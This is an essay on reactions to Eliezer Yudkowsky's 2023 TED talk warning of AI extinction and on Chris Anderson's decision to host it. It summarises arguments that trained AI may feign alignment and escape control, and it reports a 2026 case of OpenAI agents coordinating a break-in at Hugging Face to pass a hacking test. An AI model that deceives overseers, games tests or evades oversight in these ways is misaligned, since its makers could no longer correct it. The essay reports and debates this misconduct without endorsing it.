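# Reactions to Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 TED Talk on AI Extinction and to Chris Anderson's Decision to Host It

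## The talk, the late invitation and the video's release

On 18 April 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI researcher and writer, told the audience of the TED conference in Vancouver that building a superintelligence with current methods would probably kill everyone. A superintelligence is an AI much more capable than humans at nearly every mental task. Chris Anderson, the head of TED, had invited him a few days earlier, and he spoke for about six minutes. People have argued since about whether the warning was sound, whether he was the right person to give it, and whether it left the public any better informed.

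TED is a nonprofit that grew out of a conference on technology, entertainment and design. It is best known for the short talks it posts online for free, which draw roughly a billion views a year. It also grants free licences for TEDx events, of which there have been more than 10,000. Local organisers, rather than TED, run these events and find the speakers.

Anderson is a British-American publisher who built a business in computer magazines and video-game websites before his foundation acquired TED in 2001. (He is not the Chris Anderson who used to edit *Wired*.) He hosted the Vancouver session. In October 2025 he announced that Sal Khan, who spoke in the same session as Yudkowsky, would succeed him as TED's "vision steward".

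Yudkowsky, then 43, taught himself and never attended high school or university. He founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and has worked since 2001 on what people now call alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. Hachette Book Group's publisher biography, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, describes him as one of the field's founding researchers. He also founded LessWrong, an online forum where many readers share his concern about AI. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published a book-length version of the warning, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

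### March 2023

The invitation came at the end of a busy few weeks for AI. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-4 on 14 March (Guzman, *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*, 2023). In its announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 was less capable than people in many real-world situations but said it showed "human-level performance on various professional and academic benchmarks".

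Two weeks later, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute was in the news. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a pause if the companies would not agree to one. The pause was supposed to be public and verifiable, but the letter did not explain how anyone would verify it. Fortune (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people had signed by 29 March, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The Decoder, a technology news site, also listed the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Gary Marcus, a critic of language models who would speak just before Yudkowsky at TED.

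Yudkowsky did not sign. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in *Time* magazine on 29 March, Yudkowsky (2023) wrote that six months would be better than nothing and that he respected the people who had signed, but that they were "asking for too little to solve it". He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, the long computations that produce a new model. He argued that countries that agreed to the halt should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and he accepted some risk of nuclear exchange if that was necessary to reduce the risk from large training runs. The article brought the subject to people well beyond its usual readers, and a reporter raised it at a White House press briefing.

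By April, Yudkowsky had already published both the warning and the remedy in a mass-market magazine. TED added a live audience and, eventually, a video.

### The session and the invitation

AI had never been a central focus at TED before 2023, Marcus recalled in *TED, AI, and the test of time* (2024). That year, the organisers gave it most of a morning. Almost two thousand people were in the room, according to MediaPost's *TED's Chris Anderson*. Axios reported in *The global elite is excited and terrified by AI* (2023) that most raised their hands when asked whether AI excited them, and again when asked whether it scared them.

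Cool Hunting's *TED 2023* (2023) lists the six speakers in order. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, went first with a live demonstration in which ChatGPT suggested a meal, used an image generator to picture it, filled a shopping basket on a grocery-delivery service and then tweeted the result. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, spoke next. She called current systems "shockingly stupid" about common sense and ethics, and said bigger models alone would not fix that. In *The urgent risks of runaway AI* (2023), Marcus warned about machine-made misinformation and proposed a global nonprofit body to regulate the technology.

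Yudkowsky spoke next. After him, Alexandr Wang, chief executive of the data company Scale AI, urged the United States and its allies to adopt AI for military use faster than their adversaries. Khan, founder of the online school Khan Academy, closed the session by presenting a chatbot tutor built on OpenAI's technology.

Accounts differ slightly on how late Yudkowsky joined this line-up. He opened the talk by saying he had been invited "suddenly" on Friday, which he offered as a sign of how fast AI was moving. That would be 14 April, four days before the Tuesday session. An investor who attended, writing on his blog VC Cafe (2023) about two weeks after getting home, put the invitation a week before the conference, so around 10 April. Both dates could be right if TED first approached Yudkowsky early in the week and confirmed the invitation on Friday. But Friday is more likely, because Yudkowsky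 was describing his own previous few days and Anderson, according to MediaPost, introduced him as someone invited just days before to add a more urgent voice.

Either way, he had very little time to prepare. He had no slides, and according to VC Cafe he read the talk from his phone.

### The argument

Yudkowsky began by saying that he had "more or less founded the field" of alignment two decades earlier so that there would be less of a rush later, and that he considered himself to have failed.

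Yudkowsky's main argument began with how companies make AI systems. A model like GPT-4 is an enormous collection of numbers. A training procedure repeatedly adjusts these numbers to improve the model's performance until it works, so engineers do not write the rules by which it answers a question. Yudkowsky called the result "giant, inscrutable matrices of floating-point numbers", and his first claim was that nobody understands how they work.

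Yudkowsky said that companies keep making AI systems larger and that at some point one of those companies will produce something smarter than humanity. He gave no date and said that nobody knows how to calculate one. His "wild guess" was that it would take zero to two more breakthroughs the size of the transformer, the 2017 design behind GPT-4 and similar models. Zero would mean that existing methods are already enough, given more computing power.

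To explain why that should end badly, Yudkowsky turned to people's hopes that it might go well. He said these hopes were so varied that he could not have refuted them all in twenty minutes, even with months to prepare. But he said there was no scientific consensus on how things would go well, no hope that had stood up to sceptical examination, and nothing resembling an engineering plan for survival that he could criticise.

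Yudkowsky did directly address the hope that training on approval will make an AI want nice things, because AI companies do train chatbots partly this way. People, or another AI system, give a chatbot's answers a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and training makes answers of the approved kind more likely. He denied that this produces a mind that wants nice things in any way that will last outside the conditions of its training. A system can learn which answers please its raters without coming to want what they want. While it is weaker than its raters, it may behave exactly as if it shared their wants. Once it is smarter than they are, it is in a situation its training never covered, and nothing guarantees that it will keep behaving that way.

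Much of his argument depends on this step, and he asserted it more than he argued for it. He said that with more time he would have explained why current methods predictably fail here, and he referred the audience to his essay known as "List of Lethalities" for the details.

Yudkowsky instead offered a weaker premise that he thought was sufficient. Listeners only had to expect that things would not go well on the first really critical try, even if they did not believe in a specific disaster. He reasoned that an AI smart enough to be truly dangerous would differ in important ways from the weaker ones on which people had tested their methods. He predicted that humanity would end up facing something smarter than itself that wanted nothing humans would recognise as valuable.

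Yudkowsky told the audience he could not predict how a conflict with a smarter AI would go. He compared it to playing chess against Stockfish, a top chess program. People can easily predict that they would lose, but not exactly how, because anyone who could predict Stockfish's moves could play that well themselves. He expected a smarter, uncaring entity to work out strategies and technologies that kill people quickly and reliably, and then to use them, rather than to send marching robot armies with glowing red eyes.

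Yudkowsky said that alignment was not impossible in principle, and that people could probably solve it with unlimited time and unlimited retries. Ordinary science assumes retries, because researchers can notice that an idea has failed and try another. He thought this case was different because everyone would already be dead after a failure. "We do not get to learn from our mistakes and try again," he said, in a line that both Axios and MediaPost quoted. Getting an unprecedented engineering problem right the first time is a lot to ask, and in his view humanity was not treating it with anything like the seriousness required. He said that some of the people leading the effort had spent the past decade joking about the danger, and that a six-month moratorium would not close the gap.

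Yudkowsky said he had no realistic plan, only a "best bad take", which was an international coalition to ban large training runs. To make the ban effective everywhere, states would have to monitor every data centre and track all sales of GPUs, the chips that training runs depend on. They would also have to be willing to risk "a shooting conflict between nations" to destroy an unmonitored data centre in a country that had not signed. This was a shorter version of his proposal in *Time*, without the mention of a nuclear exchange.

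He did not expect any of it to happen. "I say this expecting that we all just die," he told the room. He said he was giving the warning anyway because it was not his place to decide alone that humanity would choose to die, and therefore to warn no one. He had heard that people outside the technology industry were getting the point faster than people inside it, and he said that maybe humanity would wake up one morning and decide to live. Anderson then came back on stage to ask how an AI could kill everyone, why it would want to, and how far Yudkowsky would go to stop it.

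### From the conference to the public

Most people who have seen the talk saw it much later. TED initially kept the live recording behind a paywall on its conference website. In early May, it appeared on the YouTube channel of a TEDx group in India under the cheerful title "Unleashing the Power of Artificial Intelligence". Some people first saw the talk there. On 7 May, *TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a LessWrong post by the user bayesed (2023), linked to the video and passed on Yudkowsky's comment that his "Sudden Unexpected TED Talk" seemed to have gone up early on a TEDx account. The video soon went private, but a copy stayed available on a file-sharing site, so people kept watching and discussing it.

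It is unclear how the channel got the file. TEDx groups had early access to TED recordings that spring. For example, UDLA (2023), a university in Ecuador, advertised a day of screenings with 68 of the year's talks before their public release. The Indian group may have had the recording for a similar purpose and posted it by accident, but that is a guess.

Because of the mix-up, some viewers who saw a TEDx name above the video and Yudkowsky reading from a phone without slides concluded that he had spoken at a small local event. Several LessWrong readers made this mistake, and others corrected them by pointing to the dates and to the Vancouver programme, which listed him. Hachette Book Group also places him on the main stage. The distinction matters for more than prestige, because a local organiser would have chosen the speaker for a TEDx talk, whereas Anderson chose Yudkowsky for this one.

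TED officially released the video on 11 July 2023, twelve weeks after the session. It runs to 10 minutes and 29 seconds in TED's catalogue, and Anderson's questions take up nearly half of that. TED titled the talk *Will superintelligent AI end the world?* (Yudkowsky, 2023). In the podcast edition's description, Yudkowsky's "simple message" is that "superintelligent AI could probably kill us all". Both the title and the description leave the question much more open than he did on stage.

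TED posted other talks from the session sooner, with Brockman's and Choi's appearing in April and Marcus's and Khan's in May, while the debate over the pause letter was still fresh. TED spreads its releases over many months, and Wang's talk also came out in July, along with several from the same conference unrelated to AI, so the gap does not by itself suggest reluctance.

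## Anderson's reasons for airing the warning, and who agreed with him

Anderson has said little in public about why he chose Yudkowsky in particular. The main evidence of his reasons is what he said about AI in general that week, along with his remark on stage that he wanted a more urgent voice.

According to MediaPost, Anderson told the audience that AI was "as significant as the advent of the internet" and called it "the most important conversation we will be having". In VOA's *Good, Bad of Artificial Intelligence Discussed at TED Conference* (2023), he said TED's role that year was to bring together the different parts of a fast-moving technology. "The conversation can't just be had by technologists," he said, and he did not want to leave it to politicians or creative people either, because AI affected everyone's future.

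Anderson never spelled out how this justified the invitation, but it contains a good argument. If the public should have a say about AI, people need to hear what worries researchers, including those who expect the worst. Without Yudkowsky, the session would have had plenty of optimism and two critics whose main complaint was that current systems are unreliable. Cool Hunting noted that Choi brought up the paperclip problem, in which an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible destroys humanity along the way. But only Yudkowsky made extinction his main subject. A talk also allowed a host to question him in front of the audience that had just heard him, which his article in *Time* did not.

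Anderson was familiar with the possibility of extinction before 2023. In 2021, he opened a podcast season about optimism by interviewing Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The description of that episode, TED's *The race to build AI that benefits humanity with Sam Altman* (2021), includes the question of whether AI will improve our lives or "destroy humanity as we know it".

All of this supports having someone warn of human extinction from AI, but it doesn't show that that person had to be Yudkowsky, speaking for six minutes on a few days' notice.

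### Four questions after the talk

Anderson began by saying that, to destroy humanity, an AI would have to escape its controls and start commanding resources in the real world. He accepted that Yudkowsky could not predict how this would happen, but asked him to sketch one or two possibilities, a question many listeners probably had too.

Yudkowsky first explained why it was hard to predict what a superintelligence would do. If you sent the design for an air conditioner back to the 11th century, people might manage to build it, but they would still be surprised when cold air came out, because it relies on a relationship between temperature and pressure that they did not know about. A superintelligence could surprise us in the same way. He still gave some examples. An AI might be extremely persuasive, or it might design a virus that gives people a cold and then changes their brains slightly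 so that they are easier to persuade. It might build its own synthetic biology, or go past biology to tiny structures with chemical bonds much stronger than the forces that hold a folded protein together. To show how much room there is to improve on biology, he mentioned existing design work on artificial red blood cells that would store oxygen in tiny sapphire vessels and carry a hundred times as much as natural ones.

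The air conditioner example is a good reason not to demand a detailed forecast. But Anderson had asked about an AI's escape, and Yudkowsky mostly described what it could make once it had access to a laboratory. He did not explain how a program in a data centre would get that access. Persuading people to help may have been his explanation, but he only mentioned it. One sympathetic LessWrong reader thought the exchange showed that the audience was still stuck on how to contain an AI that has no body.

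Anderson then asked whether this was really a likely pathway. "Which part?" Yudkowsky replied. "That they're smarter than I am? Absolutely." He pulled a face and the audience laughed. Anderson said he had meant the AIs' motives rather than their intelligence, and they went on to discuss those. Yudkowsky therefore never said how likely he thought any of these routes was, or how sure he was that one of them would work.

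The third question was why AIs would want to do this when they do not feel envy, jealousy or anger. It was the most useful of the four, because the talk had not explained why an AI indifferent to human values would kill anyone. Yudkowsky answered that the danger was "convergently implied" by almost any of the strange goals that training might produce, meaning that very different goals would lead to the same behaviour. For example, an AI that always wanted to make more tiny molecular squiggles would keep using more material. It could have other goals too, as long as it could never satisfy this one. Yudkowsky compared this to people always wanting more galaxies full of happy lives. Such an AI could kill everyone as a side effect, or to stop humans from building a rival superintelligence, or by using up all the chemical energy on Earth.

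That answers Anderson, who had assumed that an AI would need something like hostility to be dangerous. But the answer depends on training leaving the AI with at least one want that has no limit. An AI could fail to share human values and still have only modest wants, and Yudkowsky gave no reason on stage to think this unlikely. A question about this would probably have tested his argument harder than any that Anderson asked.

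In his last question, Anderson said some people in AI worried that Yudkowsky's views were strong enough to make him "a very destructive figure". He asked whether Yudkowsky drew a line anywhere or thought anything would be justifiable to prevent extinction.

Yudkowsky replied that he did not think "anything" would work, and that stopping AI would take states and international agreements. He had not proposed that individuals use violence, and he said the "killer argument" against it was that it would not work. That is a practical objection, but Anderson had asked what would be justifiable. Yudkowsky did not say on stage whether such violence would be wrong even if it worked, and Anderson did not press him.

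Yudkowsky said his proposal involved force because all international agreements tend ultimately to rest on it, against countries that sign and countries that don't. A LessWrong reader objected that this is false. Many agreements on trade, climate and nuclear disarmament have no force behind them, the reader wrote, and countries keep them because they want good relations and expect others to retaliate in kind if they cheat.

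The reader seems right about treaties in general, but it is less clear that the objection hurts the proposed ban. Threatening to withdraw from the agreement if someone violates it only works if everyone survives the first violation, and Yudkowsky believes one secret training run could kill everyone. The objection does undermine his suggestion that the proposal was fairly ordinary, because threatening to bomb a country for breaking a treaty it never signed is unusual and needs its own defence.

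Anderson closed by telling Yudkowsky that he was "definitely not the only person" to propose an international reckoning on AI. The remark was generous, but it blurred the difference between Marcus's proposal for a nonprofit regulator and Yudkowsky's for a ban that states would be willing to fight over.

### How Anderson questioned Brockman

Earlier in the session Anderson had given Brockman a longer and tougher interview. *跟TED演讲学英文* (2024), a Chinese blog post for learners of English, has a transcript. Anderson started with admiration ("how the hell have you done this?"), but he was worried that OpenAI's models had gained abilities nobody designed, simply by getting bigger. He asked why, if the models could surprise their makers, there wasn't "a huge risk of something truly terrible emerging".

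Brockman said this was a matter of degree, scale and timing. OpenAI released its systems step by step so that people could correct them while the tasks were still easy to check. Anderson replied that, as he had understood it, OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit to hold the big companies to account and, if necessary, slow the field down. Arguably the opposite had happened, since ChatGPT had made Google and Meta rush to catch up. He asked Brockman to argue that this was responsible and not reckless.

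Brockman said that the alternative was to build something very powerful in secret and hope to have got the safety right before switching it on, which terrified him. He added that OpenAI had feared people would use GPT-3, an earlier model, to tip elections, but that the main misuse had turned out to be Viagra spam. The audience laughed, but Anderson pressed him. He asked whether Brockman would open a box that very probably held glorious gifts for everyone but, according to the small print, had a one per cent chance of unleashing "unimaginable evils on the world".

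Brockman said "Absolutely not," then argued that the choice was unrealistic because computers and algorithms would keep improving whatever OpenAI did. If nobody combined these advances along the way, he argued, somebody would eventually do it all at once, and society would have had no time to adjust.

Anderson pressed Brockman harder than he pressed Yudkowsky. He asked a harder version of the question when Brockman gave a light answer, but he moved on after Yudkowsky met the question of likelihood with a joke about intelligence. A lack of time may partly explain this, since the organisers had added Yudkowsky late. Still, Anderson missed an obvious chance to test the two men's arguments against each other. Yudkowsky had just called for a halt on training, but he never had to answer Brockman's point about sudden progress, which is one of the main objections to a halt.

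### Anderson's later remarks

Since then, Anderson has rarely commented directly on the talk, but he has often returned to the subject of AI. In 2024 he discussed his concerns about AI with the editor James Harding in Tortoise's *Chris Anderson on why the internet is making us meaner*. A year later he was a guest on *The 'crushing' collapse of tech ideals*, a podcast episode from the British technology news site UKTN. According to the episode's summary, he discussed why developments in AI are "terrifying" and his broader disappointment with the technology industry.

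The fullest record is Anderson's interview with Sam Altman at TED on 11 April 2025, published in The Singju Post's *Transcript of OpenAI's Sam Altman on the Future of AI Safety*. Anderson asked why people had left OpenAI's safety team. Altman pointed to the company's safety record, but Anderson replied that a record was irrelevant with a technology growing this fast, when the fear was that "we may wake up one day and the world is ending". He asked whether OpenAI could shut things down quickly if it saw a danger. He also read out a question, suggested by one of OpenAI's own models, about who had granted Altman the moral authority to reshape the destiny of the species.

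Later Anderson brought back a version of the box, this time with a red button. Pressing it would probably give Altman's baby son an unbelievable life but carried a ten per cent chance of destroying him. Altman, like Brockman, said he would not press it, and that he did not see his work that way. Anderson asked whether the companies could agree to slow down a bit, and whether Altman would attend a small summit on safety limits. Altman said he was more interested in what hundreds of millions of users wanted.

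Viewers disagreed about how tough the interview was. *Chris Anderson interviews Sam Altman at TED 2025* described Altman as often seeming annoyed by the sharper questions. A LessWrong commentary, *OpenAI 13 Altman at TED and OpenAI Cutting Corners on Safety* (2025), praised the button question but criticized Anderson for going easy on Altman elsewhere. When Altman asked for an example of how power had corrupted him, Anderson offered only OpenAI's move towards becoming a for-profit company, and immediately added that he did not think money was Altman's motive.

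When Altman remarked that Anderson was clearly not a big fan of AI, Anderson replied that he used it every day and that "you can't divide people into those camps". His answer is probably the best guide to his position in 2023 as well. He took the possibility of catastrophe seriously enough to keep raising it with the people building AI, and he wanted them to go more slowly, but that is far from expecting everyone to die or wanting a ban backed by airstrikes. His choice of Khan, an enthusiast for AI tutoring, to succeed him at TED fits this mixture of hope and worry, though it would be a stretch to read it as a verdict on Yudkowsky.

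### Support from the room and from LessWrong

Several people thought TED was right to include the warning, though they did not necessarily believe it. The clearest case is Marcus, who disagreed with Yudkowsky. Writing a year later, he called TED "a pretty optimistic place, on the whole" and said that, to its credit, it had given time to "AI's darkest pessimist". Marcus had also been one of the speakers, so he was not a neutral judge of the programme.

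Vidra, the investor who writes VC Cafe, thought that TED "did a good job balancing the promise of AI with the dangers". He called Yudkowsky's talk perhaps the most controversial of the conference and its message scary. His one complaint was that he had heard no real answers to the risks, apart from a general sense that the industry needed an ethical code and that regulators needed help setting boundaries. He did not mention the ban that Yudkowsky had proposed as an answer.

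Leberecht (2023), in *We Are All Going to Die, Thanks to AI*, focused more on how the speakers came across. He described the "astonished faces" of Yudkowsky's audience, which included many committed technology optimists. Yudkowsky seemed to be already grieving. The people building AI did not strike Leberecht as "particularly trustworthy", because their concern came across as casual and they had obvious commercial reasons to press ahead. This is a fair reason to be wary of the builders' reassurances. It isn't evidence that Yudkowsky was right, since a sincere person with nothing to sell can still be mistaken, and Leberecht did not claim that it was.

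LessWrong readers who watched the recording saw something similar in the audience's reaction. People laughed uneasily during the talk and gave it a standing ovation at the end. One reader guessed that they stood because Yudkowsky seemed genuine. He showed raw emotion, spoke bluntly and did not appear to be trying to impress anyone, which fitted the familiar figure of the scientist warning of disaster, whom nobody expects to be a good speaker. The reader thought a smoother speaker might have made the ideas more respectable but would also have given the audience more reason to suspect an ulterior motive, and suggested putting both skilled communicators and unpolished experts on stage. Another reader, who had just called Yudkowsky a bad public speaker, said this was an excellent point and conceded that Yudkowsky had sounded less condescending than usual.

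Other readers found the applause harder to interpret. One found it hopeful, taking it as gratitude to a man who was trying to save humanity. Another was disturbed that people could clap so enthusiastically for such a dire warning. A handful of people had also stood that morning for Brockman, whose message was close to the opposite of Yudkowsky's.

The laughter was just as ambiguous. Some of it followed lines that Yudkowsky clearly meant to be funny. One reader pointed out that other laughs came where a normal TED talk would have had a joke, which Yudkowsky had no time to rehearse. Another reader thought that people laugh at a danger when they are too worried to ignore it but do not want to act on it. That reader thought it would be awful to share such a fear with a laughing audience, but still considered the invitation and the applause a significant improvement on being ignored.

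## Objections to the speaker, the argument and the emphasis

### The speaker

Some of the harshest criticism of the talk came from people who share Yudkowsky's fear of AI extinction. One LessWrong reader, who called him the reason they work in the field, thought the talk was much better than his other public appearances but "still terrible". They blamed his lack of skill at talking to the public, not the short notice, and considered this a different skill from talking to people who already agree with you. They thought he should either learn it quickly or make way for others.

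The critic worried most about polarisation, by which they meant people hardening for or against the idea of AI risk rather than splitting by political party. In the critic's view, a speaker who irritates people makes them want him to be wrong, so they look for counterarguments and give those too much weight. One comment in the same thread added that governments would struggle to regulate AI if half the experts opposed it, and that some companies might push ahead partly out of spite.

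Another reader disagreed, and thought Yudkowsky was good at avoiding polarising statements without softening his views. They thought he was better at it than Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, whose remarks sounded more politically coded to them. They also asked what the critic was comparing Yudkowsky with. The critic replied that commentators often brought up Yudkowsky's statements with obvious annoyance, but not those of Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark or Stephen Hawking, who had put the case less stridently. The critic admitted that Yudkowsky was also the most vocal, which could explain the difference.

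This evidence is anecdotal and concerns everything Yudkowsky had said in public. His *Time* article, which discussed airstrikes on data centres, had come out less than three weeks before the talk and could by itself explain much of the annoyance. The critic also softened the objection after another reader suggested that a lack of polish had made Yudkowsky seem honest. The critic reasoned that if condescension is what polarises people, and this talk did not sound condescending, then perhaps Yudkowsky did not need to improve much, at least for short prepared talks. The objection therefore applies more strongly to his interviews than to his six-minute TED talk.

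One reader thought newcomers could not follow the talk because it presupposed arguments and technical details they would not have known. The reader attributed this to Yudkowsky having spent so long talking to people who had heard him before, and wanted specific examples of how an AI could take over, as well as basic steps such as why an AI might want resources. The transcript supports this, since Yudkowsky discussed resources only when Anderson asked about motives.

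The same reader saw a problem with their own advice, since a specific scenario might have led people to argue about whether that one scenario could happen. Something like this happened with the examples Yudkowsky gave Anderson. Another reader found the tiny machines too close to science fiction and thought talk of "squiggles" made the danger sound like a joke. They would have preferred examples involving nuclear sabotage, a trading crash that leads to war, or blackmail of important people, but they liked the comparison with chess, because most people already know what it is like to lose to a computer without seeing how.

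Readers who wanted a better delivery disagreed on what that meant. One recommended a slow, deep voice and a calmer manner, saying the talk's "hysteric vibes" were justified but still put people off. Another, who had written a book to help teachers use ChatGPT and often spoke to them about AI, thought Yudkowsky was at his best when he sounded sincerely angry. This reader felt he was too close to despair to reach people new to the subject, but did not want him to fake another mood. They wrote that it would be better for everyone to be sincere and for the movement to choose its spokespeople partly by how well they communicate.

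That seems the most sensible version of the complaint, because it is about who should be on stage and includes no call to action. But all these readers were guessing how people unlike themselves would react to the talk.

### The argument

Marcus objected to the prediction. In April 2024, as the next TED conference opened, he reviewed how the previous year's AI talks had held up. He faulted Brockman because OpenAI's image tools were still full of bugs, and Khan because a newspaper review had found his chatbot tutor making mistakes in basic maths. He thought Choi had been right that language models were unreliable, and that he himself had been right that bad actors would use them. Marcus wrote that Yudkowsky had warned that AI was "(inevitably!) going to kill us all", and that he was happy to report that so far it hadn't.

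He judged that the "realists", meaning Choi and himself, were better calibrated than the optimists or the pessimist, but he added that the safe year did not guarantee that we would always be safe.

The hedge matters more than the score because Yudkowsky gave no date, and his guess of zero to two more breakthroughs could easily mean many years. Suppose someone in April 2023 gave him an even chance of being right and thought that, if he was, there was a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe within a year. After a year without catastrophe, that person should lower the 50 per cent only to about 49. Marcus could also never have given Yudkowsky full marks, because no one would have survived to score the forecast if it had come true. It is fair to complain that such a forecast is hard to test, but that doesn't mean it has failed.

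A year was also too short to judge the optimists. In a post for the first anniversary of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien (2026) recalled that by 2025 AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, were automating software work that took hours. That progress makes Brockman's enthusiasm look more justified than it did to Marcus in 2024.

Marcus had given better reasons the previous year, when he joined Yudkowsky and Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then on leave at OpenAI, on the writer Coleman Hughes's podcast. Aaronson published the transcript as *Will AI Destroy Us?* Marcus agreed that machines would eventually become smarter than people, in ten years or perhaps a thousand. But he thought it presumptuous to assume that they would by default want something that led to our deaths, because AI systems had so far shown no real wants beyond what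 people programmed into them. He also thought it would be hard to kill everyone, since some people would be in Antarctica and some would survive any given disease.

Yudkowsky had already mentioned one scenario that would reach Antarctica, in which an AI builds so many power plants that the Earth's surface becomes too hot for people. Marcus's point about wants is harder to answer with a scenario, and it is the point to which events in 2026 are most relevant.

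In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that about 700 agents took part over six days, where earlier accounts had suggested one or two, and that about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents were trying to work out how to get past a common test of hacking ability.

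This bears on Anderson's question at the TED session about how an AI could escape its controls, which Yudkowsky had mostly skipped, because these agents did so without being superintelligent. It also bears on Yudkowsky's doubt about training on approval, since agents that attack another company to get past a test are a fairly clear case of pursuing success in a way their makers did not intend. Marcus's 2024 remark that machines were no closer to having the means or the motive to wipe us out is much harder to defend after this.

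But the break-in is not evidence that agents want to kill anyone, and Yudkowsky did not defend the step from an agent that cheats to one with limitless wants on stage. People also discovered the break-in, investigated it and had a chance to correct the problem, which is the kind of retry he said we would not get. He could reply that the critical try will come with a smarter system, and the incident cannot settle whether he is right.

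The other new evidence is the judgement of Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit. While at OpenAI, he invented the method of training on human feedback that Yudkowsky criticised in the talk. In September, Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that there was now a "meaningful risk" of catastrophically and irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term. He estimated the risk at 4 per cent over one year and 15 per cent over three, and said these numbers expressed his own beliefs and did not come from a precise model.

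Christiano gave two main reasons. First, AI may soon be able to do all the work of AI research, so each improvement in AI would speed up the next. Second, developers train AI agents to maximize reward, which could lead the agents to seek power and cover their tracks. He wrote that recent incidents suggested this was "not just a theoretical possibility".

Christiano's 15 per cent can't be compared directly with Yudkowsky's expectation that we all just die, because it covers only three years and includes the chance that nobody builds a superintelligence in that time. Yudkowsky was talking about what happens if somebody does. Their views on that question are closer, since Christiano expects that we would permanently lose control of a superintelligence built without more robust alignment. He said that most people could then die, which is still a weaker claim than that everyone probably would.

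In November Christiano was, if anything, more worried about the timing. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reported his view that, without a slowdown, there was a one in three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. Christiano also thought that no single current approach had better than even odds of keeping such a system under control. He was not reviewing the TED talk in either place, and his agreement does not prove its argument, but it makes the talk difficult to dismiss as one eccentric speaker's private fear.

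### The emphasis

People can accept that AI is dangerous and still think Yudkowsky warned the public about the wrong danger. Marcus has held a view like this since at least June 2023, about seven weeks after he and Yudkowsky both spoke at TED. He had signed the pause letter in March, but according to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023), he did not sign a later one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. He asked why its signatories were working on AI at all if they really believed in that risk.

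Briefly's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus* carried the same interview. Marcus wanted people to focus on dangers he found more realistic. For example, someone could use AI to manipulate the markets, and if Americans wrongly blamed Russia, the dispute could escalate into nuclear war. His short-term worry was that the people best at spreading disinformation would win elections.

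On Hughes's podcast that year, Marcus still treated this as a difference of degree. He thought extinction unlikely, but called it a real worry that machines would cause "mayhem" because we cannot make them do what we want. He was also alarmed that Microsoft had kept its chatbot Sydney running after it behaved strangely, and saw in this how much a company could decide by itself. He agreed with Aaronson that it was not time to bomb data centres, but wanted countries to start drafting treaties in case the problem Yudkowsky described arose later.

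In the same discussion, Yudkowsky replied to the argument for focusing on nearer problems. He said that if AI were guaranteed to do no more harm than social media, we should go ahead and take the benefits. He thought researchers were working on small problems because they could solve them, and that the solutions would not scale to the large one. Aaronson disagreed, saying that science usually advances by working on small pieces of a big problem, and that researchers working on present harms can see whether their fixes work. He accepted that there might not be enough time for this approach, which is Yudkowsky's main point.

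By September 2026 Marcus had moved from doubting the extinction warning to blaming it. He was responding to the case of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic. On 9 September Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because AI could cause human extinction, and public attention to the subject then surged (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #81*). He repeated the warning on television, to Anderson Cooper and later in PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026). Christiano was among those who backed him (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

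Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, was answering Coxon's interview with Cooper, not the 2023 TED talk. He defended Coxon against personal attacks and thought he was a useful witness to what people inside the companies believe. But he argued that a decade of "Doomer" talk had made those companies richer and more powerful, because investors hear that AI could kill everyone and put in billions more. He thought that this concentration of power was itself dangerous and that the safety research the same people funded had not produced a working solution.

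The post discusses Yudkowsky's book with Soares. Marcus called it the best attempt he had seen to explain how AI could wipe out humanity, but still found that explanation unconvincing.

Warnings of enormous power plausibly attract some investors, but investors had other reasons to put money into AI, such as products that hundreds of millions of people use, and Marcus did not separate the effects of the two. He also listed the pause letter among the Doomers' publicity successes, although he had signed it. If frightening talk does raise money for AI companies, his own warnings might too. *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026) reported in October that Marcus expected AI to cost lives and thought the White House was wrong to let companies police themselves.

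The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in *Prospect* that October, objected that journalists had assumed the people who make AI must know best and had let the industry set the terms of the debate. He was also responding to Coxon, and to Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, but he did not want to argue over the number. He quoted the linguist Emily Bender on how the news was constructing expertise, a remark about coverage in autumn 2026, not about TED.

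Ball's criticism fits Brockman's role in the 2023 session better than Yudkowsky's, because Yudkowsky ran no AI company and was asking governments to stop the industry's largest projects. But Yudkowsky rested part of his case on his own standing when he told the audience that he had more or less founded the field, so the question of whose expertise to trust applies to him too.

The charge of wrong emphasis is weak as a complaint about the TED programme. The audience in Vancouver heard about more immediate problems first and at greater length, from Marcus and then from Choi, who Axios reported had called for developers to redesign AI systems and teach them common sense and human values. But someone who found Yudkowsky's video online could easily have watched it without the other two talks.

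## Whether the talk informed or misled the public

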